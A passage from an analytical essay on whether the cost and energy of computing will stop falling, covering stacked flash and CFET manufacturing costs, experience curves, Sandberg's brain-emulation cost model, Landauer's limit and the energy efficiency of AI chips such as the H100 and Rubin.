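| Layers | Flash (f = 0.95, v = 0.05, l = 0) | Layer-by-layer memory (f = 0.70, v = 0.30, l = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 55 |

Kioxia's cost curve for memory built layer by layer falls to a minimum of about 60 percent of the starting cost at four or five layers, returns to the starting cost at around 12, and reaches about 50 times that cost at 64. Kioxia sells flash and was arguing against a competing product, so its inputs may be pessimistic, but the shape of the curve does not depend much on them. If every added layer ruins some fraction of the chips, the losses multiply, and with enough layers they outweigh the savings from shared steps.

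Flash memory now has a version of this problem. Manufacturers can etch a hole only so deep, so they build tall stacks in parts and repeat the etch for each part. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 400단 넘은 10세대 V낸드 공개*, reports that Samsung's newest flash has more than 400 layers in three parts and stores at least 58 percent more bits per unit area than the generation before. SK hynix planned to start mass production of a 375-layer design by the end of 2026, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix moves 375-layer NAND into mass production, replacing tungsten with molybdenum*. The company had called it a 400-layer product internally, and TechSpot notes that manufacturers may give up some layers to protect yield. Versions with 480 and 604 layers are in development.

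Layer count is also a poor guide to density. Shilov (2026) reports in *Kioxia and Sandisk sample world's densest 3D NAND* that the companies' 332-layer chip stores over 29 gigabits per square millimetre, more than Samsung's 400-layer flash.

SemiAnalysis' *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken* estimates that the cost per bit of flash has fallen by around 21 percent a year since stacking began. Edwards (2023), in *‘Two wafers are better than one’ for 3D flash*, reports a lower figure from a 2023 conference talk by Siva Sivaram, then president of technology and strategy at Western Digital. Sivaram compared four flat generations with four stacked ones and found that the average cost reduction per generation had fallen from 24 percent to 11 percent. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because 11 percent per generation would match 21 percent a year only if generations came about twice a year, which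 they did not. Sivaram was making a case for his own company's approach, but he was also admitting to weak progress in its main product, so his figure deserves some weight.

Analysts disagree about layers for the same reason. SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper* describes adding layers as the cheapest way to improve flash. Sivaram called it the worst way, and preferred to shrink the cells sideways and use the area better. In SemiWiki's 2020 model, the cost per bit fell by 30% with each generation, then levelled out at 300 to 400 layers unless processes or equipment improved greatly. The industry has now reached that many layers. Flash therefore shows that devices can keep getting cheaper at a fixed size for a decade or more, and it may soon show how such a decline ends.

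### Stacked logic repeats more of the work

Logic is harder to stack cheaply than flash memory. The layers in a flash array are all alike, so one hole can define all of them, whereas a processor's gates are connected in irregular ways and each layer needs its own pattern. *Cost Modeling and Projection for Stacked Nanowire Fabric* (2017) finds that two separately made layers of logic take more than twice as many manufacturing steps as a flat chip, because the manufacturer makes both layers in full and then has to connect them. By the condition above, such a stack does not make gates cheaper.

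A reader commenting on Hanson's *Slowing Computer Gains*, on Overcoming Bias, argued that shrinking let the same steps produce more transistors, each of which used less energy. Layering does neither, the reader said, so it is nearly irrelevant unless the process itself becomes dramatically cheaper. This is true of logic layers made separately, but not of layering in general, because adding layers to flash lets the same etch produce more cells.

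The technology that chipmakers plan to use next lies between these two cases. The two kinds of transistor in CMOS logic, n-type and p-type, sit side by side today. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other. Manufacturers can build it in two ways:

- In a monolithic CFET, they build both transistors on one wafer. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes patterning and processing the whole structure in a single sequence of steps, so the two levels share some of the work, as in flash.
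- In a sequential CFET, they make the lower transistor first, bond a second wafer on top and use it for the upper one. This lets them choose the best material for each, but it duplicates many of the steps that form transistors.

The sharing affects cost. Semiconductor Engineering's *Will CFETs help the industry go vertical* reports two sets of estimates. Researchers at Tokyo Electron, which makes chip equipment, expected a monolithic CFET wafer to cost about the same as an existing process with buried power lines, and a sequential one about 12 percent more. A later study by imec, a Belgian research centre, and Soitec, a wafer maker, estimated that monolithic wafers would cost 15 percent more than wafers of nanosheets, today's most advanced transistors, and sequential wafers 30 percent more.

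To see what this does to the cost of a gate, one needs the gain in density. Imec's roadmap, as Tom's Hardware describes it, keeps the distance between neighbouring control electrodes at 42 nm from its A10 node, around 2030, through A7 and A5. The height of a standard block of logic falls from 98 nm at A10 to about 80 nm at A7, where CFETs are the leading candidate. The footprint therefore falls by 18 percent. Combining this with the estimates from imec and Soitec gives:

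| Type of CFET | Wafer cost × footprint | Cost per gate |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 1.15 × 0.82 | 6% lower |
| Sequential | 1.30 × 0.82 | 6% higher |

These are small changes for a node that takes about three years, and they leave out yield. Later CFET nodes could do better. By A5, around 2035, imec expects a height of 64 nm, which would cut the footprint by another 20 percent. If wafers cost no more than at A7, gates would get cheaper by the same amount. But part of that reduction comes from narrower cells and finer wiring, so it still depends partly on shrinking.

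Schuddinck, Bufler and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from the same kind of comparison in *PPAC of sheet-based CFET configurations for 4 track design*. They find that side-by-side transistors are unsuitable for the most compact cells, which leaves CFETs as the cost-effective way to build them. However, a CFET can be the best option at a given density without making a gate cheaper than it was at the previous node.

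No manufacturer sells CFET chips in 2026. The most publicised advance is IBM's nanostack, a sequential design with its upper and lower transistors offset like bricks. IBM reports nearly twice as many transistors per unit area as in its 2 nm technology, or nearly 100 billion on a chip the size of a fingernail. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) puts the first products about five years away. IBM has not published costs, but Tom's Hardware's *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology* lists a second advanced wafer, bonding and thinning, and chips lost to misalignment as likely costs. If together these doubled the cost of a wafer, the nearly doubled density would leave the cost per transistor about the same.

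Other companies are at a similar stage. In 2026, Samsung showed stacked transistors with a 42 nm spacing, but not complete circuits at that size (Ohara, *Samsungが次世代CFETの試作に成功！*, 2026). TSMC has demonstrated a working CFET memory cell and plans to adopt CFETs some time after its 2029 processes. Forecasts for the A7 node range from 2031 (Lapedus, *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs*) to 2033 (imec's newer roadmap). SemiWiki's 2020 model put the first CFETs in 2024 or 2025, so allowing for more delay seems sensible.

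Stacking transistors four or more levels high looks harder in logic than it was in flash. *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (2026) examines a process that patterns the active silicon of four levels together, then builds two levels from the front of the wafer and two from the back. According to the paper, building all four from one side could make the shared structure 370 nm tall, which would be extremely difficult to etch and fill. One etch serves hundreds of layers in flash, but making one sequence of steps serve even four is already a struggle in logic. SemiWiki's 2020 model projected that the cost per transistor would fall by 13 percent per node with three and four levels. But the same model projected a fall of 28 percent per node up to roughly the present generation, which recent wafer prices do not support.

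### Do costs fall with experience?

There is a more general argument that gates will get cheaper, which does not depend on any particular technology. The cost of many products has fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made has doubled. Economists call a plot of cost against cumulative output an experience curve or learning curve. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reserves the name Wright's law for the hypothesis that this curve follows a power law:

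$$C(Q) = C_1\,Q^{-w}$$

Here Q is cumulative output, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of Q cuts the unit cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−w). The traditional figure is 20 percent, which corresponds to w = 0.32. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) warns that the early examples behind this figure almost certainly come from a biased sample.

Walden Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, applied the idea to transistors in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*. He plotted the cost of a switch against the total number made, from mechanical switches through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and found one steady decline. He considered Moore's law only a special case of the learning curve, and because the decline had continued through several complete changes of technology, he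 expected it to continue after transistors stop shrinking.

Wright's law and Moore's law are easy to confuse because they give the same forecast while output grows exponentially. If cumulative output Q grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law predicts that cost falls at the constant rate wg, which looks like Moore's law. The forecasts differ when growth slows. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by 14 percent a year when cumulative output doubles every 18 months, but by only 2 percent a year when it doubles every ten years.

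A fixed gate size is a problem for Rhines's forecast because shrinking accounted for much of the growth in output. A factory that doubled the number of transistors on each wafer doubled its output without processing more silicon. At a fixed gate size, output can grow only through more silicon or more layers, so gates would get cheaper more slowly even if Wright's law held exactly. Rhines accepted that the annual decline would slow as the cumulative total became very large, but he expected it to continue indefinitely.

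Rhines's plot also counts memory bits and logic gates as the same kind of switch. By his figures, logic gates fell from half of all switches to 0.4 percent over 20 years, with memory bits making up the rest. The average cost of a switch could therefore keep falling because of flash memory even if the cost of a gate did not fall. One of his examples of a promising new memory was 3D XPoint, whose cost rises after five layers in Kioxia's model.

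A learning curve also does not show what caused the decline. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that when cumulative output is the curve's only variable, the effects of research done in the same period are counted as effects of production experience. In chipmaking, the most important result of that research was smaller transistors. Shrinking accounts for more than the whole decline in Intel's figures, because processing a unit of area got more expensive at every node. The figures don't show that Intel learned nothing, since much of the extra processing was needed to make transistors smaller, so a fair test needs a process that stayed the same.

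### What old processes show

Mature nodes such as 28 nm come close to testing whether gates get cheaper at a fixed size, and their early factories have had time to pay off their machines. If experience alone lowered costs by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, and there had been three doublings since 2014, the cost of a wafer would have fallen by about half.

Prices for older chips do not appear to have fallen, and TSMC's planned price increase for 2027 includes 28 nm. Splitting Infinity's view implies that they should fall, because nearly any country can obtain chip technology that is about ten years old, and competition should then lower prices. China already leads the world in producing older chips.

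The price increase is weaker evidence than it seems. Once a foundry has paid off its machines, it can keep the saving as profit instead of lowering its prices, if demand is strong. Inflation also hides part of any decline. At 3 percent inflation, a wafer whose price stays the same for ten years becomes about a quarter cheaper in real terms. Foundries don't publish what it costs them to make wafers on old processes, so how far that cost has fallen is uncertain.

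Paying off equipment differs from learning because the saving lasts only as long as the old machines do. A foundry that replaces them or adds capacity has to pay for new machines, even at an old node such as 28 nm. The record of mature nodes is compatible with modest real reductions in cost, but it doesn't support the idea that a gate of constant size keeps getting cheaper at close to the old rate.

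### A floor under the cost of computing?

If each of these savings is limited, the cost of computing might eventually stop falling. Anders Sandberg assumed something like this in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), a forecast of when a brain could be scanned in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. He generated 100,000 random scenarios, drawing for each one the amount of computing needed, a budget of between a million and a billion dollars, and dates for the necessary progress in scanning and neuroscience. He then checked when, if ever, the budget would buy enough computing power.

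He projected future computing power per dollar by fitting an S-shaped curve to historical data. Such a curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, which implies a minimum cost of computing. In version 1.2 of the model, 20 percent of scenarios never reached the necessary hardware. With the economist William Nordhaus's historical data instead, the share was 51 percent.

Hanson's *Computing Cost Floor Soon?*, on Overcoming Bias, replied to an earlier version in which costs came close to their floor by about 2040. He accepted that physical quantities have limits and that costs could fall more slowly. But he found it very implausible that costs would soon stop falling forever, especially at a level far above the cost of the brain's components, which seem far from optimal. He also objected that the largest budget in the model never grows, as if economic growth had stopped.

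His complaint about budgets is correct but makes little difference within a century, since growth of 2 percent a year multiplies a budget by only about seven, while the costs in the model vary by far more. A commenter on the same blog gave a better defence by pointing out that Sandberg's floor implies only that simulating proteins may always cost more than using real ones. That could be true even if artificial devices became cheaper than biological ones at every task except imitating them.

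The model gives little evidence that the price of computing has a floor. It estimates the ceiling on computing power per dollar by extending a curve through data that had not yet levelled off, and such data barely constrain where the ceiling lies. In Sandberg's results for 2100, the 90 percent interval for computing power per dollar runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second, a range of 37 orders of magnitude. The upper end is physically absurd. Sandberg cites an estimate that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, so a dollar would have to buy trillions of kilograms of the best possible computer.

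Sandberg acknowledged this weakness in Appendix B, where he called the S-curve pessimistic because physical limits do not obviously imply a minimum economic cost per operation, and a rich enough civilisation might afford vast resources. He therefore also tried an exponential, which has no floor. Every scenario then eventually reaches the necessary hardware, but the median date for the first emulation is 2115, compared with 2064 for the S-curve. The date is later because the exponential follows the slower long-run trend and ignores the faster progress after 2000. The 2064 median also excludes scenarios in which emulation never arrives, so the two medians are not directly comparable.

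In the discussion of Hanson's post, one participant tried fitting a curve made of several exponentials with different growth rates. This did not help, because the growth rate after a future change could take any value without worsening the fit to past data. The participant suggested asking experts for upper limits instead. Past prices alone cannot show whether prices have a floor, so the argument has to rest on how chips are made.

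On those grounds, the case that costs will flatten is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2014. The cost of a transistor at the newest nodes has been level or rising. The industry never moved to larger wafers, yields are close to their maximum for all but the largest chips, and stacked memory has reached the height at which modellers expected its savings to end. Splitting Infinity adds that the industry has tested alternatives at every step for over 60 years and kept the best. Rival technologies have not displaced CMOS despite the enormous rewards for doing so, and some have basic handicaps. Optical components, for instance, must be 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. The essay concludes that progress will end in perhaps 30 years.

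Some of its supporting arguments are weaker. It expects little from AI in chip design because arranging and wiring a circuit is an NP-hard problem, meaning no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case. But a layout can improve without being perfect, and engineers have never had perfect ones. Past alternatives to CMOS had to catch up with it while shrinking made it 20 to 30 percent cheaper every year, so their failure is weaker evidence against new alternatives than it looks. Catching up will be easier once the cost of CMOS stops falling.

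Costs would keep falling for a while even if invention ended. By the estimates above, the hardware rental of a gate would fall by a factor of about 16 if competition lowered the gross margin on a wafer from 66 percent to 20 percent, factories used their machines for ten years instead of five, and owners kept their chips for 32 years instead of three. That equals about eight years of the old 30 percent annual decline, but it could happen only once.

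The disagreement then comes down to assumptions about materials, capital and energy:

- **Materials.** A permanent floor requires that no future process makes switches in far fewer steps than today's does. Silicon itself is not the obstacle, since nearly all of the cost of an advanced wafer comes from what the factory does to it. Hanson's side must assume that someone eventually finds a way to form many gates at once, as flash makers did for memory cells. Splitting Infinity considers atom-by-atom manufacturing and expects it to make better chips but not cheaper ones.
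- **Capital.** Those who expect a floor must assume that chipmaking machines never become much cheaper relative to what they produce. Those who expect further declines need somebody to pay for the research. Bajarin argues that today's rising costs might have forced a pause at the leading edge if AI companies had not been willing to absorb them. If that demand weakened, costs could stop falling for a long time without having reached any physical limit.
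- **Energy.** Sandberg's model leaves out the cost of energy, and he notes that a fuller version would have to trade it off against the cost of hardware. For the cost of an operation to keep falling, energy must also get cheaper, or each operation must use less of it.

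## The least energy an operation can use

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ordinary chips can't get near this minimum because their signals have to stand out from thermal noise and charge the wires that carry them. Estimates of the practical limit for these chips range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of times the thermodynamic minimum.

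### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The minimum exists because the basic laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one. A memory that may hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, but after erasure it always holds a 0, so it has only one. The total number of possible states cannot fall, so the number for the surroundings must at least double. The lost bit turns into random motion in the surroundings, which is heat.

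Entropy measures this. It equals k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Doubling the number of states adds k ln 2 to the entropy. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes T times as much heat, so at 300 kelvin (27 °C)

$$Q \ge kT\ln 2 = 1.38\times10^{-23}\times 300\times 0.693 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

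*The Reversible Computing Scaling Path* (Frank, 2022) explains that this minimum energy applies when a machine discards a bit without using the other information it holds. If the machine computed the bit from data it still has, it can reverse the calculation and return the bit to 0 without using the minimum energy. Ordinary logic discards information. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible input combinations, so nobody can tell from the 0 which combination produced it. If both inputs are random, two bits of information go in and only about 0.8 of a bit comes out.

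For half a century, physicists could study the principle only through thought experiments. The first test, in 2012, used a single microscopic particle that a laser held in one of two positions. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe how they measured the heat released by erasing this one-bit memory. The heat fell as they erased more slowly, and levelled off at kT ln 2. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) extended the tests to tiny magnets, which are closer to practical storage. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) reports measuring both the work put in and the heat given off. Earlier studies had measured only one or the other.

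A newer version uses a cantilever, a tiny springy beam whose tip can rest in either of two energy valleys, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, first merge the valleys, so that the tip wanders between them and the information is lost. They then separate the valleys again with the landscape tilted, so that the tip settles in the chosen one. Members of the group had already reached the Landauer limit, with an uncertainty of 1 percent, with erasures lasting about a fifth of a second. Faster erasure takes more energy, about 1.5 times the limit at about 9 milliseconds, according to the formula the 2026 paper fits to its simulations.

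These experiments leave little doubt that the minimum is real and that a slow enough device can reach it. But the devices were laboratory memories, millions of times slower than a transistor.

### Why ordinary chips stop much sooner

A CMOS gate turns its whole signal energy into heat each time it switches, so a stronger signal uses more energy. But thermal motion occasionally flips a weak signal. The chance that a random fluctuation reaches an energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT). A billion gates that each work a billion times a second for 30 years perform about 10²⁷ operations. To keep errors down to about one over that period, E has to be kT ln 10²⁷, or 62 kT. That is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, 90 times the Landauer limit.

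Transistors also need enough voltage to make "on" distinguishable from "off". *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) traces this to the same thermal spread of electron energies that causes leakage. A transistor's current when on is at most e^(qV/kT) times its current when off, where V is the voltage swing and q is the charge of an electron. A ratio of a million therefore requires at least 0.36 volts at room temperature.

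Frank puts the smallest workable energy on a transistor's control electrode at about 2 electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so this is about 110 times the Landauer limit. It applies to a transistor of the smallest possible width with nothing attached. A gate in a real circuit has to do much more:

| What a real gate adds | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Wider transistors, for speed | 10–20 |
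| Stray capacitance inside the transistors | about 2 |
| Two transistors on each gate input | about 2 |
| Fan-out: each output feeds several gates | about 3 |
| Wires between gates | about 2 |

Together these factors come to between 240 and 480. The industry's 2015 technology roadmap implied somewhat more, 375 to 600. Frank multiplies 2 eV by about 500 to estimate that the practical energy of a bit in ordinary CMOS will level off near 1,000 eV (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules), about 56,000 times the Landauer limit.

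The later estimate from Frank and Edwards is similar. They expect the energy of a typical signal to stop falling around 2030, at 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules), about 70,000 times the Landauer limit. In 2023 they estimated that signal energy would fall by another factor of about two on the roadmap, and could fall by a factor of about eight before thermal noise became a problem.

Other published figures look far lower, partly because they count different things. Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* reports that silicon uses a few thousand times the Landauer limit per logical operation and is unlikely to get below about 100 times. That floor is close to Frank's 2 eV for a bare transistor, so it probably leaves out the wires and the fan-out. Erik DeBenedictis, also of Sandia, included wires, which he thought took 75 to 90 percent of the energy.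 In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (Muehlhauser 2014), he said he expected a plateau near 10,000 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and then a new approach that would lower it to 2,000 kT by 2030. The 0.2 femtojoules that Frank and Edwards expect for that year is about 48,000 kT.

Frank's group develops reversible computing, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary computing is close to its energy limit. But its own calculations show that ordinary gates can use somewhat less than 0.2 femtojoules, a figure that assumes normal supply voltages. When Frank and Edwards let the voltage drop to about half the threshold voltage, ordinary gates did up to 25 times as much work for the same power. The full gain appeared only at very low power, with gates running slowly. The keV figure is therefore a limit for conventional fast chips, not for every use of CMOS.

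### Running chips cold

Cooling a computer lowers the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature, but doesn't reduce the minimum total energy once refrigeration is included. At 4 kelvin the limit is 75 times smaller than at 300 kelvin. However, even a perfect refrigerator uses (300 − 4)/4 = 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from something at 4 kelvin to surroundings at 300 kelvin. Adding the joule itself makes 75, which cancels the gain exactly. The same cancellation happens at every temperature, because the total energy used per joule of heat removed rises by the same factor as the limit falls.

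Real refrigerators are much less efficient than perfect ones. Frank assumes that large-scale cooling to 4 kelvin multiplies total energy use by 1,000. Cold does reduce leakage, which lets designers lower the voltage, so an ordinary chip could save more than the Landauer limit alone suggests. Even so, the chip would have to use less than a thousandth of its normal energy for cooling to reduce total electricity use.

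### An upper bound in operations per joule

Buyers of computing care about useful arithmetic, and each floating-point operation switches many gates. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how many such operations a joule could ever buy from irreversible CMOS. They count two kinds of energy per operation:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

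The first term is the energy of one transistor switch, Q_S, times the number of switches, N_T. Q_S starts from the Landauer limit for erasing one bit and adds a margin for reliability, so N_T corresponds to the number of bit erasures per operation. The second term is the energy needed to charge N wires of average length L and capacitance per metre C_L to a voltage V.

| Input, for one 4-bit operation | Range |
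|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The estimate for the number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It needs 16 AND gates and 12 adders, or roughly 300 transistors after some trimming. About a tenth of the transistors on a chip typically switch in each cycle, so the lower end of the range is 30. The upper end allows for control circuits and for designs in which more of the transistors switch. Real chips have a lot of this overhead. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle.

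Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times, spreading the draws evenly on a logarithmic scale. The results centre on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that an operation's energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does when a circuit multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performed 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so the limit was 207 times higher. In their summary, they put the remaining room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a similar figure of about two orders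 of magnitude within the current chip paradigm, and about six in all if technology came close to the Landauer limit.

This bound is hard to reconcile with Frank's. At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, a complete 4-bit operation uses 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about as much as Frank and Edwards expect a single logic signal to use. Divided among 300 switches, the middle of the range, that energy comes to 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each, or about 250 times the Landauer limit.

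The estimates differ because they assume different amounts of engineering progress. The roadmap that Frank and Edwards rely on keeps the voltage near today's and shrinks the spacing of transistors only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037. Ho and colleagues treat those values as the pessimistic end of their ranges. At the optimistic end, voltage falls to 0.1 volts and wires become 15 times shorter than the roadmap implies. They also treat leakage as negligible, which is doubtful at such low voltages. They cite work in which leakage makes operating below about 0.2 volts wasteful, and they leave better modeling of this regime to later work. Their figure is best read as the most that irreversible CMOS might achieve after long development, and Frank's as roughly where the industry's present plans lead.

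### The gap in 2026

Nvidia's 2026 generation of AI chips, Rubin, provides a newer comparison. Nvidia lists the combined speed of 40,000 of these chips, which we divide by 40,000 to get the speed of one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives each chip's power as roughly 1.8 kilowatts. The model's limits below use the same squared rule for number formats as before.

| Format | Operations per second, one chip | Operations per joule | Model's limit | Gap |
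|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (training) | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240× |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120× |
| 16-bit | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130× |

Nvidia also quotes a 4-bit speed for inference (running a finished model) that is over 40 percent higher than the training figure. The inference figure may include operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero, so the training figure is safer to use. The gaps differ between formats because the squared rule does not fit this chip well. Under that rule, Rubin would do 16 times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, but it does only about 9 times as many.

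At 16 bits, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, after some four years. The gain appears to be 14-fold if Rubin's 4-bit speed is compared with the H100's 16-bit speed. The 16-bit efficiency of the best chips has barely changed since 2024, when Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) listed Meta's MTIA at up to 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule. Rubin's designers evidently focused on narrower numbers. Going by the speeds and power that Tom's Hardware reports, Rubin does about 2.6 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as its predecessor, but only about 1.25 times as many 8-bit ones. Few bits are left to remove after four, so the gains from narrower numbers will run out.

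Rubin is also close to the bottom of the model's range. With the most pessimistic wire inputs, the limit is about 2.4 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, about a quarter more than Rubin achieves. A modest further gain would rule out the low end of the range, but the central estimate is still two orders of magnitude above Rubin.

### When energy per operation stops falling

In *Slowing Computer Gains*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that the energy per gate operation will fall to the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit "somewhere around 2035 or so". After that, only reversible designs could lower it further. Later in the post he dates the resulting slowdown to "about 2030 or so", without explaining the difference. He probably meant 2035, since he repeats that date in *A Future Of Pipes* (2013).

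Taken literally, the prediction is decades too early. Frank and Edwards put the smallest switching energy of a transistor alone at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules in 2022, which is 1,700 times the Landauer limit. Transistor efficiency had improved by about 24 percent a year since 1997. At that rate, transistors would reach the limit around 2057, and real gates, which also have wires and fan-out, would reach it later. However, the improvement stops long before then on the roadmap.

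Hanson's date is much more plausible if it refers to the practical limit. Frank and Edwards expect the energy of a logic signal to stop falling around 2030. From then on, a gate running at normal speed could save energy only by recovering part of its signal energy instead of turning all of it into heat. Hanson may have been roughly right about when the turning point comes but wrong about the energy at that point by a factor of tens of thousands.

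If energy per gate operation stopped falling, operations per joule could still rise for a while, because designers can also get more arithmetic out of each gate operation. Frank and Edwards compare two supercomputers that each led the world rankings, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Efficiency rose about 42,000-fold between them, or 53 percent a year. Better transistors account for a factor of 200 and better architecture for a factor of 208. If transistors can improve by only another factor of two, nearly all of any further gain has to come from architecture.

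The longer record also shows slowing. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of operations per joule every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years since. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still shows leading AI chips improving by roughly 40 percent a year, which doubles their efficiency every two years. If that rate continued from Rubin's 4-bit efficiency, chips would reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit around 2042, with a range of 2038 to 2047 for limits one standard deviation either side. At the 16-bit comparison's rate of about 12 percent a year, they would reach it in the late 2060s. Neither date is a good forecast, because the faster trend has relied on number formats with fewer bits and the slower one follows a format that Nvidia no longer favours.

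### Energy's share of the cost

Energy can become a large part of the cost of computing before or after energy per operation stops falling. For supercomputers, this happened while energy per operation was still falling. DeBenedictis told Muehlhauser in 2014 that a computer cost about as much to power over its lifetime as to buy. But buyers of AI chips pay much more for the hardware, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, still describes energy costs as small relative to hardware costs.

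Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 that sold for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity, or 10 percent of its price, if it ran constantly at 700 watts for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. This leaves out the rest of the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that at peak load, other parts of the servers multiply the power of the AI chips by 1.53, networking and management equipment by a further 1.14, and cooling and losses by 1.4. The whole facility then draws 2.44 times as much power as the chips, which raises the electricity bill per chip to about $7,500, a fifth of the combined cost of chip and energy. Energy's share would be smaller if the cost also included the other equipment and the building, or if the chip sat idle some of the time.

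Much of the $30,000 is the seller's profit. At a 75 percent gross margin, which Bajarin reports for graphics processors, the chip costs $7,500 to make, the same as the cost of its energy. Ho and colleagues also noted that power costs were becoming comparable to manufacturing costs before the markup. If competition forced prices down towards manufacturing costs, energy could make up half of the bill without any change in technology.

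Otherwise the shift depends on whether performance per dollar or performance per joule improves faster. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, slightly faster than the 40 percent for performance per joule, so energy costs grow relative to hardware costs by only about 6 percent a year. At that pace, energy would take about 22 years to go from a quarter of the chip's price to equalling it. If energy per operation stopped falling while performance per dollar kept growing 49 percent a year, it would take only three and a half years. These figures are only a guide, because number formats are counted differently in the two trends and a better design often saves both money and energy.

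### If energy per operation is fixed

Suppose energy per operation stops falling altogether. Cheaper gates then reduce only the first term of the cost formula R/s + pE, so an operation never costs less than pE. With the H100's figures, and energy for the whole data centre included, cheaper chips would have this effect:

| Price of the chip | Energy over five years | Total | Cost per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
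| $30,000 | $7,500 | $37,500 | 1 |
| $3,000 | $7,500 | $10,500 | 0.28 |
| $300 | $7,500 | $7,800 | 0.21 |
| Free | $7,500 | $7,500 | 0.20 |

The first tenfold fall in the price of the chip makes an operation 3.6 times cheaper. All later falls combined can make it at most another 1.4 times cheaper. Frank uses an equivalent formula to argue that the cost of conventional computing cannot fall below a certain minimum, provided that the price of delivering a joule has a lower limit. Cheaper electricity would reduce that minimum in proportion.

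An H100 still uses roughly 200 times as much energy per operation as Ho and colleagues' limit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for 5 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations on an H100 at its peak speed, or about 10²² at the limit. A recent frontier training run takes around 10²⁶ operations, according to Ostrovsky, so the electricity for the chips alone would cost about $2 million on H100s and $10,000 at the limit.

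A fixed energy per operation also makes it harder to use cheap gates. Frank and Edwards calculate that, over the roadmap to 2037, denser chips could do about 14.6 times as much work per unit area but would produce about eight times as much heat. A chip that now draws 700 watts would draw 5,600. To keep the heat constant, a processor running at 3.18 gigahertz would have to slow to 440 megahertz, and its output would then rise only about twofold, in line with the small improvement in efficiency. Slowing an ordinary gate at a given voltage saves no energy per operation, so Hanson's argument depends on a different kind of gate that wastes less energy per operation when it runs more slowly.

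## Why slower gates waste less energy

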